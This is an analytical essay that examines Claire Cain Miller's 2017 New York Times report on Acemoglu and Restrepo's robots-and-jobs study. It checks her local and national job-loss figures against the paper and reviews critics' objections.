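# Claire Cain Miller's Reporting on Acemoglu and Restrepo's Study of Industrial Robots and Jobs

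## The article and the study it reported

On 28 March 2017, The New York Times published Claire Cain Miller's article "Evidence That Robots Are Winning the Race for American Jobs". It reports on a working paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University about how industrial robots affected employment and wages in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They found that areas whose industries adopted more robots lost jobs and pay relative to other areas, and they also estimated losses for the whole country. The economist Dean Baker soon objected to two of Miller's claims, and the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, used her article as a main example in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, a report on press coverage of automation.

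Miller joined the Times in 2008 and covered the technology industry before moving to The Upshot, the paper's section for policy and economics. She writes there about gender, families and the future of work, according to Key Step Media. The section's hallmarks are data graphics and an analytical approach to news, according to Family Action Network's *David Leonhardt*, a profile of its founding editor.

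The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organization, had released the study as working paper 23285 the day before. Researchers circulate working papers for comment before peer review, and the NBER prints a notice saying so at the front of each one.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *Robots and Jobs*, tried to measure how robots had affected jobs in places where they had already arrived. Earlier studies, then in the news, had estimated how many jobs machines could do. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put 47 percent of American workers at risk over two decades, and the World Bank put 57 percent of jobs at risk in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at the separate tasks inside each occupation and estimated 9 percent. These figures are not estimates of job losses, because a firm may decide that the machine costs too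 much, and a worker who loses one job may find another in a growing industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo wanted to measure the effect that remained after such adjustments. They published the paper in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020, three years after Miller reported it.

### Robots, commuting zones and the employment ratio

The paper covers only industrial robots, which Acemoglu and Restrepo define, following the International Federation of Robotics, as automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose machines. These robots need no human operator, and firms can program them to weld, paint, assemble, package or move materials. Looms, cranes, elevators and coffee makers don't qualify, because they have a single purpose, cannot be reprogrammed or need an operator. The definition also excludes software and automated warehouse storage systems, though the storage systems may well replace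 workers. Car makers own 39 percent of the robots in use, and electronics firms own another 19 percent.

The "robots" in Miller's headline are only a small part of automation. The Economic Policy Institute calls them "one sliver of automation" and complains that the press overlooked the paper's findings on the rest. When Acemoglu and Restrepo ran similar tests on computers and on capital equipment as a whole, they found no comparable harm to employment.

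Acemoglu and Restrepo compare commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work. Economists use these zones to approximate local labor markets because many people work outside their home county. The study includes 722 zones, covering the United States except Alaska and Hawaii.

The study's main outcome is the employment-to-population ratio, the share of a population that has a job. If 60,000 of a zone's 100,000 people work, the ratio is 60 percent, and the loss of 1,000 jobs lowers it by one percentage point. Unlike the unemployment rate, it also takes into account people who have given up looking for work.

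### Why robots could lower or raise employment

Acemoglu and Restrepo begin with a model in which an industry makes its product by completing a list of tasks. Robots can do the tasks up to some point on the list, and only people can do the rest. As robotics improves, that point moves further along the list, so workers lose the newly automated tasks and the same output takes fewer people. This is the displacement effect. But firms automate because robots are cheaper, and the savings raise demand for labor, which is the productivity effect. Part of this effect comes from prices, because an industry with lower costs charges less, sells more, and needs more people for the tasks it has not automated. The rest comes from scale, because lower costs let the whole economy produce more.

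The net effect on employment depends on how much money a robot saves. If a robot costs almost as much as the workers it replaces, firms still switch and workers still lose their tasks, but output hardly rises to make up for it. Acemoglu and Restrepo write the saving as π = 1 − Qγ/W, where Q is the price of a robot, W is the wage and γ is the productivity of a worker relative to a robot. In their simplest case, where robots so far do very few tasks, the change in employment is proportional to π − 1, with −1 representing displacement and π the effect of higher productivity. They assume a saving of 30 percent, so higher productivity makes up for three tenths of the employment that displacement removes.

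Acemoglu and Restrepo write that robots may have a positive or a negative effect on employment and wages. This is true in their general model, where employment can rise if robots spread mainly through industries in which labor's share of output is unusually high. In the simplified case, employment can only fall, because a robot always costs something and π therefore stays below 1. Wages can still rise or fall. This restriction on employment does not affect the comparison of commuting zones, which could show either gains or losses. It does affect the national figures, because Acemoglu and Restrepo compute those from the simplified equations.

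### The 2016 theory and the "different winner"

Miller opens by saying that Acemoglu and Restrepo had changed their minds. In her account, they had described a future a year earlier in which people come out ahead, and now they had "declared a different winner."

The race in Miller's headline comes from *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016), which added the creation of new tasks, in which people have an advantage over machines, to the account of displacement and productivity. *The race between machines and humans* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016), a column for general readers, gives examples from the late nineteenth century, when cranes replaced dock workers and railroads replaced stagecoaches while engineers, machinists, conductors and modern managers found work that had not existed before. Acemoglu and Restrepo also reported that occupations with 10 percentage points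 more new job titles at the start of a decade grew about 5 percent faster over the next ten years, and that the extra growth of such occupations accounts for about half of the rise in American employment between 1980 and 2007. This correlation does not establish that automation prompted the new work.

The theory offers a reason for optimism. Automation makes labor cheaper, which weakens the incentive to automate the next task and strengthens the incentive to create new tasks for people, so a burst of automation tends to correct itself. But workers end up worse off if it has become permanently easier to invent ways to automate than to invent new tasks. If capital becomes cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines end up doing everything in the model. Acemoglu and Restrepo had explained why people kept up in the past and what would have to hold for that to continue, but they had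 not predicted whether it would. They closed the column by asking for evidence on how robots affect employment.

The 2017 paper partly answers that request. Acemoglu and Restrepo call it "only a first step" and say it omits, among other things, any technological response to the change in wages, such as the creation of new labor-intensive tasks. It therefore can't show whether automation is outpacing the creation of those tasks. In their column on the 2017 results, they added that nothing in them supports the view that technology will make most jobs disappear. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary from a month later, repeats their caution that net effects are hard to measure. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo still treated new tasks as the counterweight to automation.

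Miller's frame still has some merit. The local estimates count every job in a commuting zone, including jobs in other industries and occupations, so new work that appeared quickly in the places that lost jobs would have reduced the measured losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo write that they found the lack of offsetting gains "perhaps somewhat surprising." Their comparison misses new work that appears in the whole country at once, or after 2007. The evidence therefore did count against the hopeful reading of 2016, at least for exposed places over 17 years. Miller also corrects her opening further down, where she calls the earlier paper a conceptual exercise and reports that offsetting jobs could still appear. Readers get roughly the right idea only if they continue past the first paragraph.

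### The people Miller quotes

Acemoglu speaks mostly about the people who lose out. Even if employment and wages recover overall, he says, "it's going to take a very long time for these communities to recover." He adds that someone who has worked in Detroit for ten years does not have the skills to go into health care. That is a plausible reason for slow recovery, but the paper does not test it. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare whole commuting zones at different dates and do not follow individual workers after they leave a job.

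Restrepo suggested that technology may create new jobs in different places from those losing them. The study describes a related but more definite mechanism. When a commuting zone makes goods more cheaply, it sells them everywhere, and the lower prices support employment elsewhere. Comparing zones cannot detect this gain, so Acemoglu and Restrepo need a model to estimate national effects from local ones.

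Miller quotes David Autor, another MIT economist, who called the paper a "first word" on its subject and not the last. Acemoglu and Restrepo thank Autor for comments, build their model partly on one that he and Acemoglu wrote, and adapt a statistical method from his work on Chinese imports. These ties make him a good judge of the method but a weaker independent check on it. Miller also reports his view that machines complement people. This need not conflict with the paper, because welding robots can displace factory workers while most other technology makes workers more useful. At an MIT conference that same month, Autor warned that jobs can survive and still get worse, as Aeppel (2017) reports in *AI & Machine Learning Disruption Timeline Conference*. His example was the electrician who used to set prices with his own customers and now installs a light switch for a customer who bought both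 the switch and the installation on Amazon.

The comparison with Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury secretary, works less well. On 24 March Mnuchin had said that the displacement of jobs by artificial intelligence (AI) was "50 to 100 more years" away, and Miller presents the paper as evidence against him. But the paper counts machines that factories installed before 2008 and has no data on AI. Miller notes that not all robots use AI, but she keeps the contrast. Murray (2017), in *Give Mnuchin a Break*, watched the recording of the interview and concluded that Mnuchin meant human-like, general intelligence, which many specialists at the time also put 50 years or more away. Mnuchin later gave a House committee much the same account. Axios reported that he told the committee he had been thinking of R2D2 from *Star Wars* and that "Robotics are here." By then he had a motive to soften the remark, and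 Murray thought him too relaxed about disruption in any case. Still, a person could hold Mnuchin's view of AI and accept every estimate in the paper. Confusing AI with other automation was common. Works (2017), in *The impact of technology on labor markets*, a summary of the paper for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, credits John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1930, with predicting unemployment from AI.

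Miller supports the contrast by citing a panel of experts. She writes that the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy polled them in reaction to Mnuchin, and that they expressed broad concern about job displacement. MIT IDE's *Survey Gives Shape to the Future of AI* (2017) describes a poll of 140 people at the initiative's conference on 8 March, sixteen days before Mnuchin spoke. Andrew McAfee, the initiative's co-director, did use that poll to answer him afterwards, according to GotchaMobi's *Hate to Break It to Steve Mnuchin, But AI’s Already Taking Jobs* (2017), a repost of a *Wired* article. Unless the initiative ran another poll in the four days between Mnuchin's remarks and Miller's article, the poll she cites came before his remarks.

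The March poll was also mixed. Respondents expected half the trucks on the road to have no human driver by 2032, which the *Wired* writer translated into 1.75 million lost driving jobs. Yet nearly 80 percent expected wage disparities to improve within 25 years as AI spread, according to Aeppel, who calls the survey informal. The *Wired* writer inferred job losses directly from what machines could do, without allowing for cheaper freight or work elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo had designed their study to avoid that inference.

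Experts can tell a reader whether a method is sound, or where to look for gains that a comparison will miss. Their opinions can also be collected more carefully than by a show of hands at a conference. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a survey that put defined scenarios of AI progress to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public, so readers can see where the groups disagree. But no survey of opinion can change an estimate for 1990 to 2007, and the opinions a reporter hears depend heavily on which experts the reporter calls. When the Kent Clark Center asked prominent economists about automation and employment, Oliver Hart of Harvard replied that displaced workers had found jobs elsewhere. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford saw little in economic history to suggest that mechanization had reduced employment, but she thought it hard to be certain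 because the answer depends on how the whole economy adjusts.

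## Job and wage losses in local labor markets

Acemoglu and Restrepo had no count of industrial robots for Detroit or any other commuting zone. The International Federation of Robotics surveys robot suppliers each year and reports totals by country and industry, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each zone's exposure to robots from the industries that employed people there. They then examined whether zones with more exposure had worse employment and wages after 1990. Miller (2017), in *Evidence that robots are winning the race for American jobs*, takes her leading figures from this comparison.

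### Measuring exposure to robots

For each of 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated how much the number of robots per thousand workers rose between 1993 and 2007. They multiplied each rise by the industry's share of employment in a commuting zone and added up the results:

exposure of zone c = Σ ℓ(c,i) × [r(i,2007) − r(i,1993)]

Here ℓ(c,i) is the share of zone c's workers in industry i, according to the 1970 census, and r is the number of robots per thousand workers in that industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo used 1970 shares because later ones might already reflect early robots or the temporary ups and downs of the 1980s.

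In Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, car making gained 21.6 robots per thousand workers and textiles gained 0.1. If a tenth of a zone's workers are in car plants, that industry adds 2.16 robots per thousand workers to the zone's exposure. The same share in textile mills adds about 0.01. Two factory towns can therefore have very different exposure, and manufacturing's share of local employment explains only about 18 percent of the variation. Exposure ranges from 0.12 to 4.87 robots per thousand workers and is highest in Detroit.

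The robot figures in the formula come from Europe, partly because the federation has no breakdown by industry for the United States before 2004. The other reason is that robots and job losses could appear together in American data even if the robots had not caused the losses. American carmakers might buy robots because unions have pushed up wages, and a recession in Detroit might change both what car plants buy and how many people have jobs.

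Economists address this problem with an instrument, a variable that predicts the supposed cause but has no other connection to the outcome. Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption by the same industries in nine European countries. If car plants in France and Sweden were also installing robots, the likely reason is that robots had improved, which has nothing to do with Detroit's economy. For each industry, they used the 30th percentile of adoption across the nine countries, because total robot use in the United States had followed that level.

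The instrument fails if something else hit the same industries on both continents. Import competition, for example, could push carmakers everywhere to automate while also eliminating American jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this and call the method no "panacea." In the paper's 2020 version, they give a further reason to trust it. European countries adopted robots faster largely because their populations were aging faster, which left them short of middle-aged production workers. That aging has little to do with how American factories fare.

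Acemoglu and Restrepo also looked for signs that robots had arrived in the places with high exposure. These places had more integrators, the specialist firms that install and program robots. This makes the exposure measure more believable, although the number of integrators is only indirect evidence of the number of robots.

### From exposure to 6.2 jobs per robot

Acemoglu and Restrepo first related the European-based measure directly to changes in employment and wages in each commuting zone between 1990 and 2007, a step known as the reduced form. One more robot per thousand workers on that measure was associated with a fall of 0.75 percentage points in the employment-to-population ratio (standard error 0.17) and a fall of 1.48 percent in hourly wages (standard error 0.32). The standard error measures an estimate's statistical uncertainty, and the usual 95 percent range extends about two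 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

These coefficients are per European-based robot, so they still had to convert them to American ones. In what economists call the first stage, each extra robot on the European-based measure went with 2.03 extra robots on the American measure (0.28). Dividing by 2.03 gives the effect of one more American robot per thousand workers:

- employment: −0.75 / 2.03 = −0.37 percentage points (standard error 0.12)
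- wages: −1.48 / 2.03 = −0.73 percent (standard error 0.22)

The country added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, so the results compare a commuting zone with average exposure to one with none. The 95 percent confidence intervals are wide: roughly 0.15 to 0.60 percentage points for employment and 0.3 to 1.2 percent for wages.

The estimated harm per robot depends on how many robots American industries installed, which Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated by scaling up three years of American data, 2004 to 2007, to 17 years. This is a weakness because adoption sped up after 2000, so the scaling probably overstates the number installed and understates the harm from each robot. The bias seems small, since the estimates were similar but slightly larger when they compared American and European adoption over 2004 to 2007 alone.

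A fall of 0.37 percentage points in employment is a loss of 3.7 jobs for every thousand people. Since not everyone works, one robot per thousand workers is only 0.6 robots per thousand people, so the loss is about 6.2 jobs per robot (3.7 / 0.6). The footnote with this calculation misprints the fall in employment as 0.005, which would produce 8.3 jobs, while the stated answer of 6.2 requires 0.0037. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the average worker in the affected zone loses about $200 a year in wages.

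The estimate of 6.2 jobs lost per robot includes jobs that disappear from shops, building and services when displaced workers spend less, so a robot does not necessarily do the work of 6.2 people. The estimate also counts only salaried jobs in the private sector. For all employment, the reduced-form coefficient is −0.43 (0.11), and dividing that by the same first stage gives about 3.5 jobs per robot. The gap between the two estimates disappears when Acemoglu and Restrepo analyze the 1990s and the 2000s as separate periods, so it is weak evidence that some people who lost private jobs went to work for the government or for themselves.

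The main estimates changed little before publication. In the 2020 version, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured robot adoption using the average of five European countries instead of the 30th percentile of nine. They reported declines of 0.39 percentage points in the employment rate and 0.77 percent in wages, and still found about six jobs lost per robot.

### Checks on other explanations

Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated the comparison for different places, industries, periods and groups. The table gives reduced-form coefficients, so its entries are comparable to −0.75 and −1.48, not to −0.37 and −0.73. Standard errors are in parentheses.

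| Comparison | Employment (percentage points) | Hourly wages (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.75 (0.17) | −1.48 (0.32) |
| Without the eight most exposed zones | −1.33 (0.37) | −2.25 (0.57) |
| Exposure from the car industry | −0.65 (0.12) | −1.40 (0.28) |
| Exposure from all other industries | −1.33 (0.36) | −1.95 (0.73) |
| Change in 1970–1990, before most robots | 0.07 (0.20) | 0.07 (0.96) |
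| Men | −1.01 (0.20) | −1.52 (0.39) |
| Women | −0.52 (0.15) | −1.46 (0.29) |

Detroit's troubles don't seem to explain the study's results. Excluding Detroit and seven other highly exposed zones, including Lansing, Michigan, and Lorain, Ohio, increases the estimated losses. The first-stage coefficient also falls to 1.08, so the estimated loss from one American robot per thousand workers rises to 1.23 percentage points, more than three times the headline figure. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

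The same goes for the car industry. Exposure from other industries has at least as large an estimated effect, though the evidence is weaker in a second set of employment figures, which the Census Bureau compiles from employers. In those figures, the coefficient for other industries is −1.84 with a standard error of 1.18, too imprecise to rule out zero.

Employment in exposed places did not lag before 1990, which is evidence that they were not already in decline. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an earlier trend as large as the later loss. The wage test is much less informative because its standard error is so large that an earlier decline of 1.48 percent, the size of the main wage effect, would also fit the data. Acemoglu and Restrepo correctly say that they found no earlier trend in wages once they controlled for industry, but the test could easily have missed one.

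Acemoglu and Restrepo also added controls in stages. The employment coefficient is −0.92 with controls only for broad regions of the country, −0.78 after adding demographics, −0.77 after adding the mix of broad industries, and −0.75 after adding Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring and the share of routine jobs. Trade with China could hardly explain the result, because exposure to robots and exposure to Chinese imports have a correlation of only 0.05. The correlation with Mexican imports is higher, at 0.43, but falls to 0.26 after the other controls are included.

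In the 2020 version, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industries with more robots increased the value of what they produced while employing fewer people. They describe these correlations as mostly descriptive, but the pattern fits automation better than general decline, because an industry that was simply failing would have produced less.

### Who lost work

Robots reduced men's employment about twice as much as women's in the main comparison, and 1.5 to 2 times as much across the different versions. Wages fell by about the same amount for both. Miller correctly reports the employment gap as "up to twice as big" and includes Acemoglu's possible explanation that women are more willing to take a pay cut to work in a lower-status field.

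She rightly labels this a guess. If many women had kept working by accepting lower pay, their average wages should have fallen more than men's, but the main estimates show almost no difference. MIT Sloan, the business school at Acemoglu's university, reports that men lost mostly manufacturing jobs while women lost mostly jobs outside manufacturing, which suggests a simpler reason. Men may have lost more work because they held more of the jobs that robots could do, while women lost work when local spending fell.

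Acemoglu and Restrepo found the largest job losses among routine manual workers, assemblers, machine operators and transport workers. In the main comparison, the effect on managers was near zero, while almost every other group lost jobs. Employment and wages fell for people who had not finished high school, high school graduates and people with some college. College graduates had a small employment loss that was barely distinguishable from zero, and people with postgraduate degrees had none.

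No occupation or education group gained, not even the most educated. The wage losses fell mainly on the lower-paid half of workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that robots may account for as much as one percentage point of the 12-point growth in the gap between high and low earners from 1990 to 2007. Miller fairly describes the people most affected as "blue-collar men without college degrees."

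### How Miller presented the local results

Near the top of her article, Miller writes that "up to six workers lost their jobs" for every robot per thousand workers, and that wages fell by as much as three-fourths of a percent. Both numbers match the local effect, 6.2 workers and 0.73 percent, but she muddles the units for jobs. The loss is about six jobs per robot, so in a zone with a million workers, one robot per thousand workers means 1,000 robots and some 6,200 lost jobs. Her sentence is correct only for a place with exactly a thousand workers. "Up to" also suggests a maximum, but the 95 percent range for the local effect runs from about 2.4 to about 10 jobs per robot.

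Miller took her local figures from the paper's local results, but other summaries were less accurate. Inverse's *New Study Confirms that, Yes, Automation Is Taking Jobs* reported that one more robot per thousand workers eliminates "two to three jobs." That figure probably comes from reading the paper's national range, 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, as jobs per thousand people. NBER attributed 5.6 lost jobs to the arrival of one robot "in a local labor market," but 5.6 is a national estimate. Boston University, Restrepo's employer, appears to have made the same mistake in *Will Robots Take My Job?*, which reported that one robot eliminates nearly six jobs "in a community."

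Miller's later explanation of the local estimates is wrong. She presents the loss of 6.2 jobs as what happens when robots arrive "in an isolated area." But none of the 722 commuting zones is isolated. They all trade with one another, and the 6.2 is a difference between zones with more and less exposure to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo discuss isolation as an assumption for extending the local result to the whole country, and they call it unrealistic. If zones did not trade, the local effect would also be the national one. Miller presents this assumption as a description of the areas studied.

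The more serious omission is that the effects are relative. Between 1990 and 2007, before any adjustment, private employment as a share of the population rose by 1.49 percentage points in the least exposed zones, which hold a quarter of the population, and fell by 0.12 points in the most exposed quarter. The number of people with jobs grew in both groups, by roughly 31 percent in the least exposed and 11 percent in the most exposed. Much of the "loss" in exposed places was therefore job growth that they missed. Readers told that six workers "lost their jobs" for each robot will picture layoffs, which the study did not count.

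Miller's wording is partly excusable because Acemoglu and Restrepo use the same language. In their own column for general readers, they write of "6.2 workers losing their jobs for every robot." But they include the qualifier "relative to other areas" in the previous sentence, and Miller had room to do the same.

She also does not mention that the study lacks robot counts by area, and in one place she reports a prediction as fact. She writes that the country added its robots "mostly in the Midwest, South and East," but the map in the paper shows where robots would be expected, given local industries in 1970 and European adoption since 1993. The predicted pattern is plausible, and data on robot integrators support it. Her remark that employment in Detroit "was greatly affected" also rests on an estimate. Detroit's exposure of 4.87 implies a loss of about 3.7 percentage points relative to an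 unexposed zone, but that number comes from applying the average relationship to Detroit, not from a separate study of the city.

Miller gets several other details right. She names the International Federation of Robotics as the source of the robot data and notes that consistent figures on the robots' monetary value do not exist, which matters because the study counts cheap and expensive robots equally. She correctly describes commuting zones as a way to measure local economies. Her list of controls (imports, offshoring, software that displaces jobs, demographics and type of industry) is accurate and unusually full for a short news article.

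But the controls cannot settle whether robots alone were responsible. Factories that install robots may adopt other labor-saving technology at the same time, such as digital monitoring, and the study would then attribute the combined effect to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo write that they "cannot rule out this possibility," even though controlling for computers and other capital hardly changed the estimates. They suggest reading the results as the effect of robots together with the changes that robots set off. Miller leaves this out and writes that robots "are to blame." Acemoglu and Restrepo departed from their paper's caution in their column three weeks after her article, where they raised the same worry and dismissed it with "This is not the case."

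## National job losses and the comparison with trade

Comparing commuting zones cannot produce a national job total, because it misses any jobs that all zones lose or gain alike. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore put their local estimates into a model of trade between zones, which produced the national figures in Miller's article.

### From local to national estimates

The model adds the jobs that cheaper goods from one zone support in the others. The size of this gain depends on quantities that cannot be estimated from the regional data, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used published estimates of how strongly employment responds to pay and how readily buyers switch between goods from different places. They also assumed a cost saving of 30 percent, in line with a report by the Boston Consulting Group.

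With those values fixed, the two local estimates (0.37 percentage points of employment and 0.73 percent of wages) determine the two unknowns that remain. One is the number of workers a robot replaces, which comes out at 6.5, within the range of recent case studies. The other, η, describes how quickly robots become more expensive as a zone installs more of them, and it comes out at 1.5. The national change in wages from one more robot per thousand workers is then:

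[(1 + η)π − η] / γ = (2.5 × 0.3 − 1.5) / 153 = −0.0049

Wages therefore fall by about 0.5 percent. Here π is again the saving from a robot, and 1,000/γ is the number of workers it replaces. A similar formula gives a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the employment-to-population ratio, or 5.6 fewer workers employed per robot. Trade between zones thus offsets about a tenth of the local job loss and almost a third of the local wage loss.

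Acemoglu and Restrepo also made a lower estimate. Heavily robotized manufacturing accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.37 points of lost local employment, and much of the rest is in construction, shops, wholesale and business services. These other losses may be local demand spillovers, which occur when displaced workers spend less. The lower estimate assumes that such spillovers do not reduce national employment. Recalculating γ from the 0.2 points alone gave 300, which means a robot replaces 3.3 workers instead of 6.5, a figure Acemoglu and Restrepo found somewhat more plausible. Doubling γ roughly halves the national results, to 0.18 percentage points of employment, 3 workers per robot and 0.25 percent of wages. They call this estimate highly conservative, since weak spending could also reduce employment nationally.

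The United States added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007. If each robot eliminated 5.6 jobs, the total loss was about 670,000 jobs, and if each eliminated 3, it was about 360,000. The totals differ because they use different assumptions about spending, and the range between them doesn't include statistical error. If the national loss scales with the local one, the uncertainty in the local estimate alone would put the higher total anywhere from roughly 250,000 to 1.1 million.

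Acemoglu and Restrepo tested how much their national estimate of 5.6 workers per robot depends on their assumptions. Reasonable changes in how readily buyers switch between goods, or in how employment responds to pay, made almost no difference. The assumed cost saving from robots mattered more. If robots save only 10 percent, the national losses are about as large as the local ones, and if they save 50 percent, the national losses shrink to 4.65 workers per robot and 0.2 percent of wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no case study with savings above 50 percent, so they considered their range broadly robust. But these tests changed only the numbers in the model, not its structure. Employment can only fall in the simplified equations, so no test of this kind could have produced a national gain in jobs.

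### The totals in Miller's article and the 2020 revision

The table sets Miller's national figures beside the estimates in both versions of the study.

| Estimate | Employment ratio (percentage points) | Workers per robot | Wages (percent) | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local effect, 2017 | −0.37 | 6.2 | −0.73 | no national total |
| National effect, all losses, 2017 | −0.34 | 5.6 | −0.5 | 670,000 |
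| National effect without local demand spillovers, 2017 | −0.18 | 3 | −0.25 | 360,000 |
| National effect, 2020 | −0.2 | 3.3 | −0.42 | about 400,000 |
| Miller's national figures | none | 3 | −0.25 | "up to 670,000" |

Miller combines the low ratio with the high total. Multiplying her three workers per robot by 120,000 robots gives 360,000 jobs, a little over half the 670,000 she prints. She mentions neither the 360,000 nor the 5.6 workers per robot used to reach 670,000. She writes "up to", which marks 670,000 as the top of a range, but she doesn't give the bottom. Both totals were easy to find because Acemoglu and Restrepo give them together in their conclusion.

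Miller also describes the 670,000 as "manufacturing jobs." That total covers losses throughout the private sector, and nearly half of the local job losses used to calculate it were outside heavily robotized manufacturing. The description fits the 360,000 better, because that calculation starts from losses in factories that use robots.

Miller's explanation of the three-worker figure has a similar problem. Using Detroit as an example, she says cheaper cars might create jobs elsewhere, while people in Detroit will probably spend less at stores. "Including these factors," she writes, each robot per thousand workers eliminates three jobs. That figure includes the gains from cheaper goods but not the reduced spending in stores. The estimate that includes both is 5.6 workers. She also repeats her earlier slip with units.

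In the 2020 version, Acemoglu and Restrepo changed the model to include services that people buy where they live, which accounts for lower local spending, and to spread the profits from robots across the country. The new national estimate is a loss of 3.3 workers per robot and 0.42 percent of wages. For 120,000 robots, that is about 400,000 jobs. The figure of 3.3 is a net loss after gains elsewhere, though the wording in Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace*, that each robot "replaced about 3.3 workers nationally," sounds like direct substitution.

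Miller's figure of three workers per robot is close to the revised estimate. Her total of 670,000 lost jobs is about two thirds higher than the revised one, and the revised wage loss is about two thirds larger than the one she gave. She could not have known the revised figures in 2017. The local employment estimate hardly changed between versions, while the higher national estimate fell by about 40 percent. The national figures depend heavily on the model, but Miller presents the 670,000 as something the study "concluded," without mentioning a model.

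### Mishel and Bivens's objections

Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens, who wrote the Economic Policy Institute's report, accept the local estimates as high-quality work but reject the national ones. Their main objection is that the model assumes full employment in both 1990 and 2007. In the model, everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one, and employment falls only because work pays less relative to people's incomes. In real economies, jobs also disappear when households, businesses and governments spend too little. Mishel and Bivens note that unemployment was lower in many of the intervening years than in either 1990 or 2007, so they see no reason to treat those two years as full employment.

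They cite the study's finding that unemployment rose in exposed zones, which should not happen in such a model. This evidence is mixed, because the rise is significant in five of the six versions of the estimate but not in the one that matches the main employment estimate, where it is 0.05 percentage points with a standard error of 0.06. Their better evidence is that robots seem to reduce employment more in a weak economy. Using employers' records, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment ratio by 0.91 points in 2004–2007 and by 1.31 points in 2004–2010, a period that includes the Great Recession.

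Mishel and Bivens also object that the model leaves out unions and other institutions that affect pay. If robots mostly displaced union members, average wages would fall partly because fewer workers had a union to bargain for them. This would appear in the model as an ordinary fall in the demand for labor. Since the wage estimate is used in calculating how many workers a robot replaces, the error would carry over into the job totals.

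Acemoglu and Restrepo had allowed for some of this by choosing a value for the response of employment to pay that is meant to cover rigid wages and the availability of disability and unemployment insurance. No direct reply from them to Mishel and Bivens has come to light. Labor supply still equals labor demand in the 2020 model, so the objection about full employment applies to it too. That doesn't mean the estimated national losses are too high. Mishel and Bivens concede that a more realistic model might produce larger losses, because robots may shift income to wealthy owners who save more of it. In that case, they argue, the government or the central bank could make up the lost spending.

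Even if the estimate is right, they say, the loss is small. Losing 670,000 jobs over 17 years is about 40,000 a year, or some 2 percent of the net jobs the country had recently been adding annually. This is a fair comparison, and Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves call the number of jobs lost so far "limited." The phrase Miller quotes, "large and robust negative effects," describes the results across commuting zones. The national total was small despite the large loss per robot because the country had few robots.

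Mishel and Bivens make another faulty comparison. They set the 0.34-point loss against a 4.1-point fall in the employment ratio for people aged 25 to 54 between 2000 and 2016, and conclude that the general decline was nearly 12 times as large. But the 0.34-point loss is in private employment as a share of the population, rather than employment in that age group. That share averaged only 35 percent in 1990, so a one-point change in it represents a different number of jobs than a one-point change in the other ratio.

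Mishel and Bivens are right that news reports neglected the results for other technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that zones whose industries invested more in capital of all kinds had, if anything, better employment and wages. Zones that added more computers per worker had slightly better employment, but in two of three versions they had significantly worse wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo overlook this when they write that the significant effects of capital investment and computers are positive, and Mishel and Bivens repeat the claim. In the 2020 version of the paper, which uses a different measure of information technology, the wage results are positive.

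The evidence is too weak to support Mishel and Bivens's conclusion that automation as a whole has been good for working-class Americans. Thriving places may buy more equipment, and Acemoglu and Restrepo say only that robots might differ from other recent technology. Much of that equipment isn't automation in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, because it helps workers do a task without taking the task away. Still, these results don't support Miller's move from robots to "automation" in general.

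### Whether automation cost more jobs than trade

Miller writes that the paper "adds to the evidence" that automation has been a bigger long-term threat to blue-collar jobs than trade and offshoring. In support, she reports that the effects of robots remained strong after controlling for imports and offshoring. But controlling for trade only separates its effect from that of robots and does not show which is larger.

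In a footnote, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that Chinese imports lowered the employment-to-population ratio by roughly 1 percentage point in a commuting zone with average exposure, about three times the 0.37 points they estimate for robots. Mishel and Bivens cite this footnote against Miller, but the comparison is less reliable than they suggest.

The China estimate is statistically significant in only one of two versions. When Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the 1990s and 2000s as separate periods, each $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker is associated with a fall of 0.159 points in the employment ratio (standard error 0.046). Over the full 17 years, the fall is 0.095 points (0.060), which is not clearly different from zero. The footnote uses the China estimate from the separate periods and the robot estimate from the 17-year comparison. If both came from the 17-year comparison, average imports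 of about $3,400 per worker would imply a loss of 0.32 points, close to the 0.37 for robots. Even the larger China estimate implies a loss of only about 0.5 points at that level of imports, if both versions measure imports on the same scale. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not show how they reached their figure of 1 point.

The study therefore estimates that Chinese imports had about one to three times the effect of robots, which is no good reason to rank robots first. Miller has a better case for ranking robots above offshoring and Mexican imports, since Acemoglu and Restrepo found no significant effect from these in either version.

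Mishel and Bivens raise the ratio from three to four for 1999 to 2007 because about 70 percent of the growth in Chinese imports came in those years. They spread the robot losses evenly over 17 years, arguing that robot use grew at the same pace in both decades. But according to the 2020 version, the United States had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s, 0.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in the late 2000s. About 70 percent of the growth in robots therefore also came after 2000, which brings the ratio back to around three.

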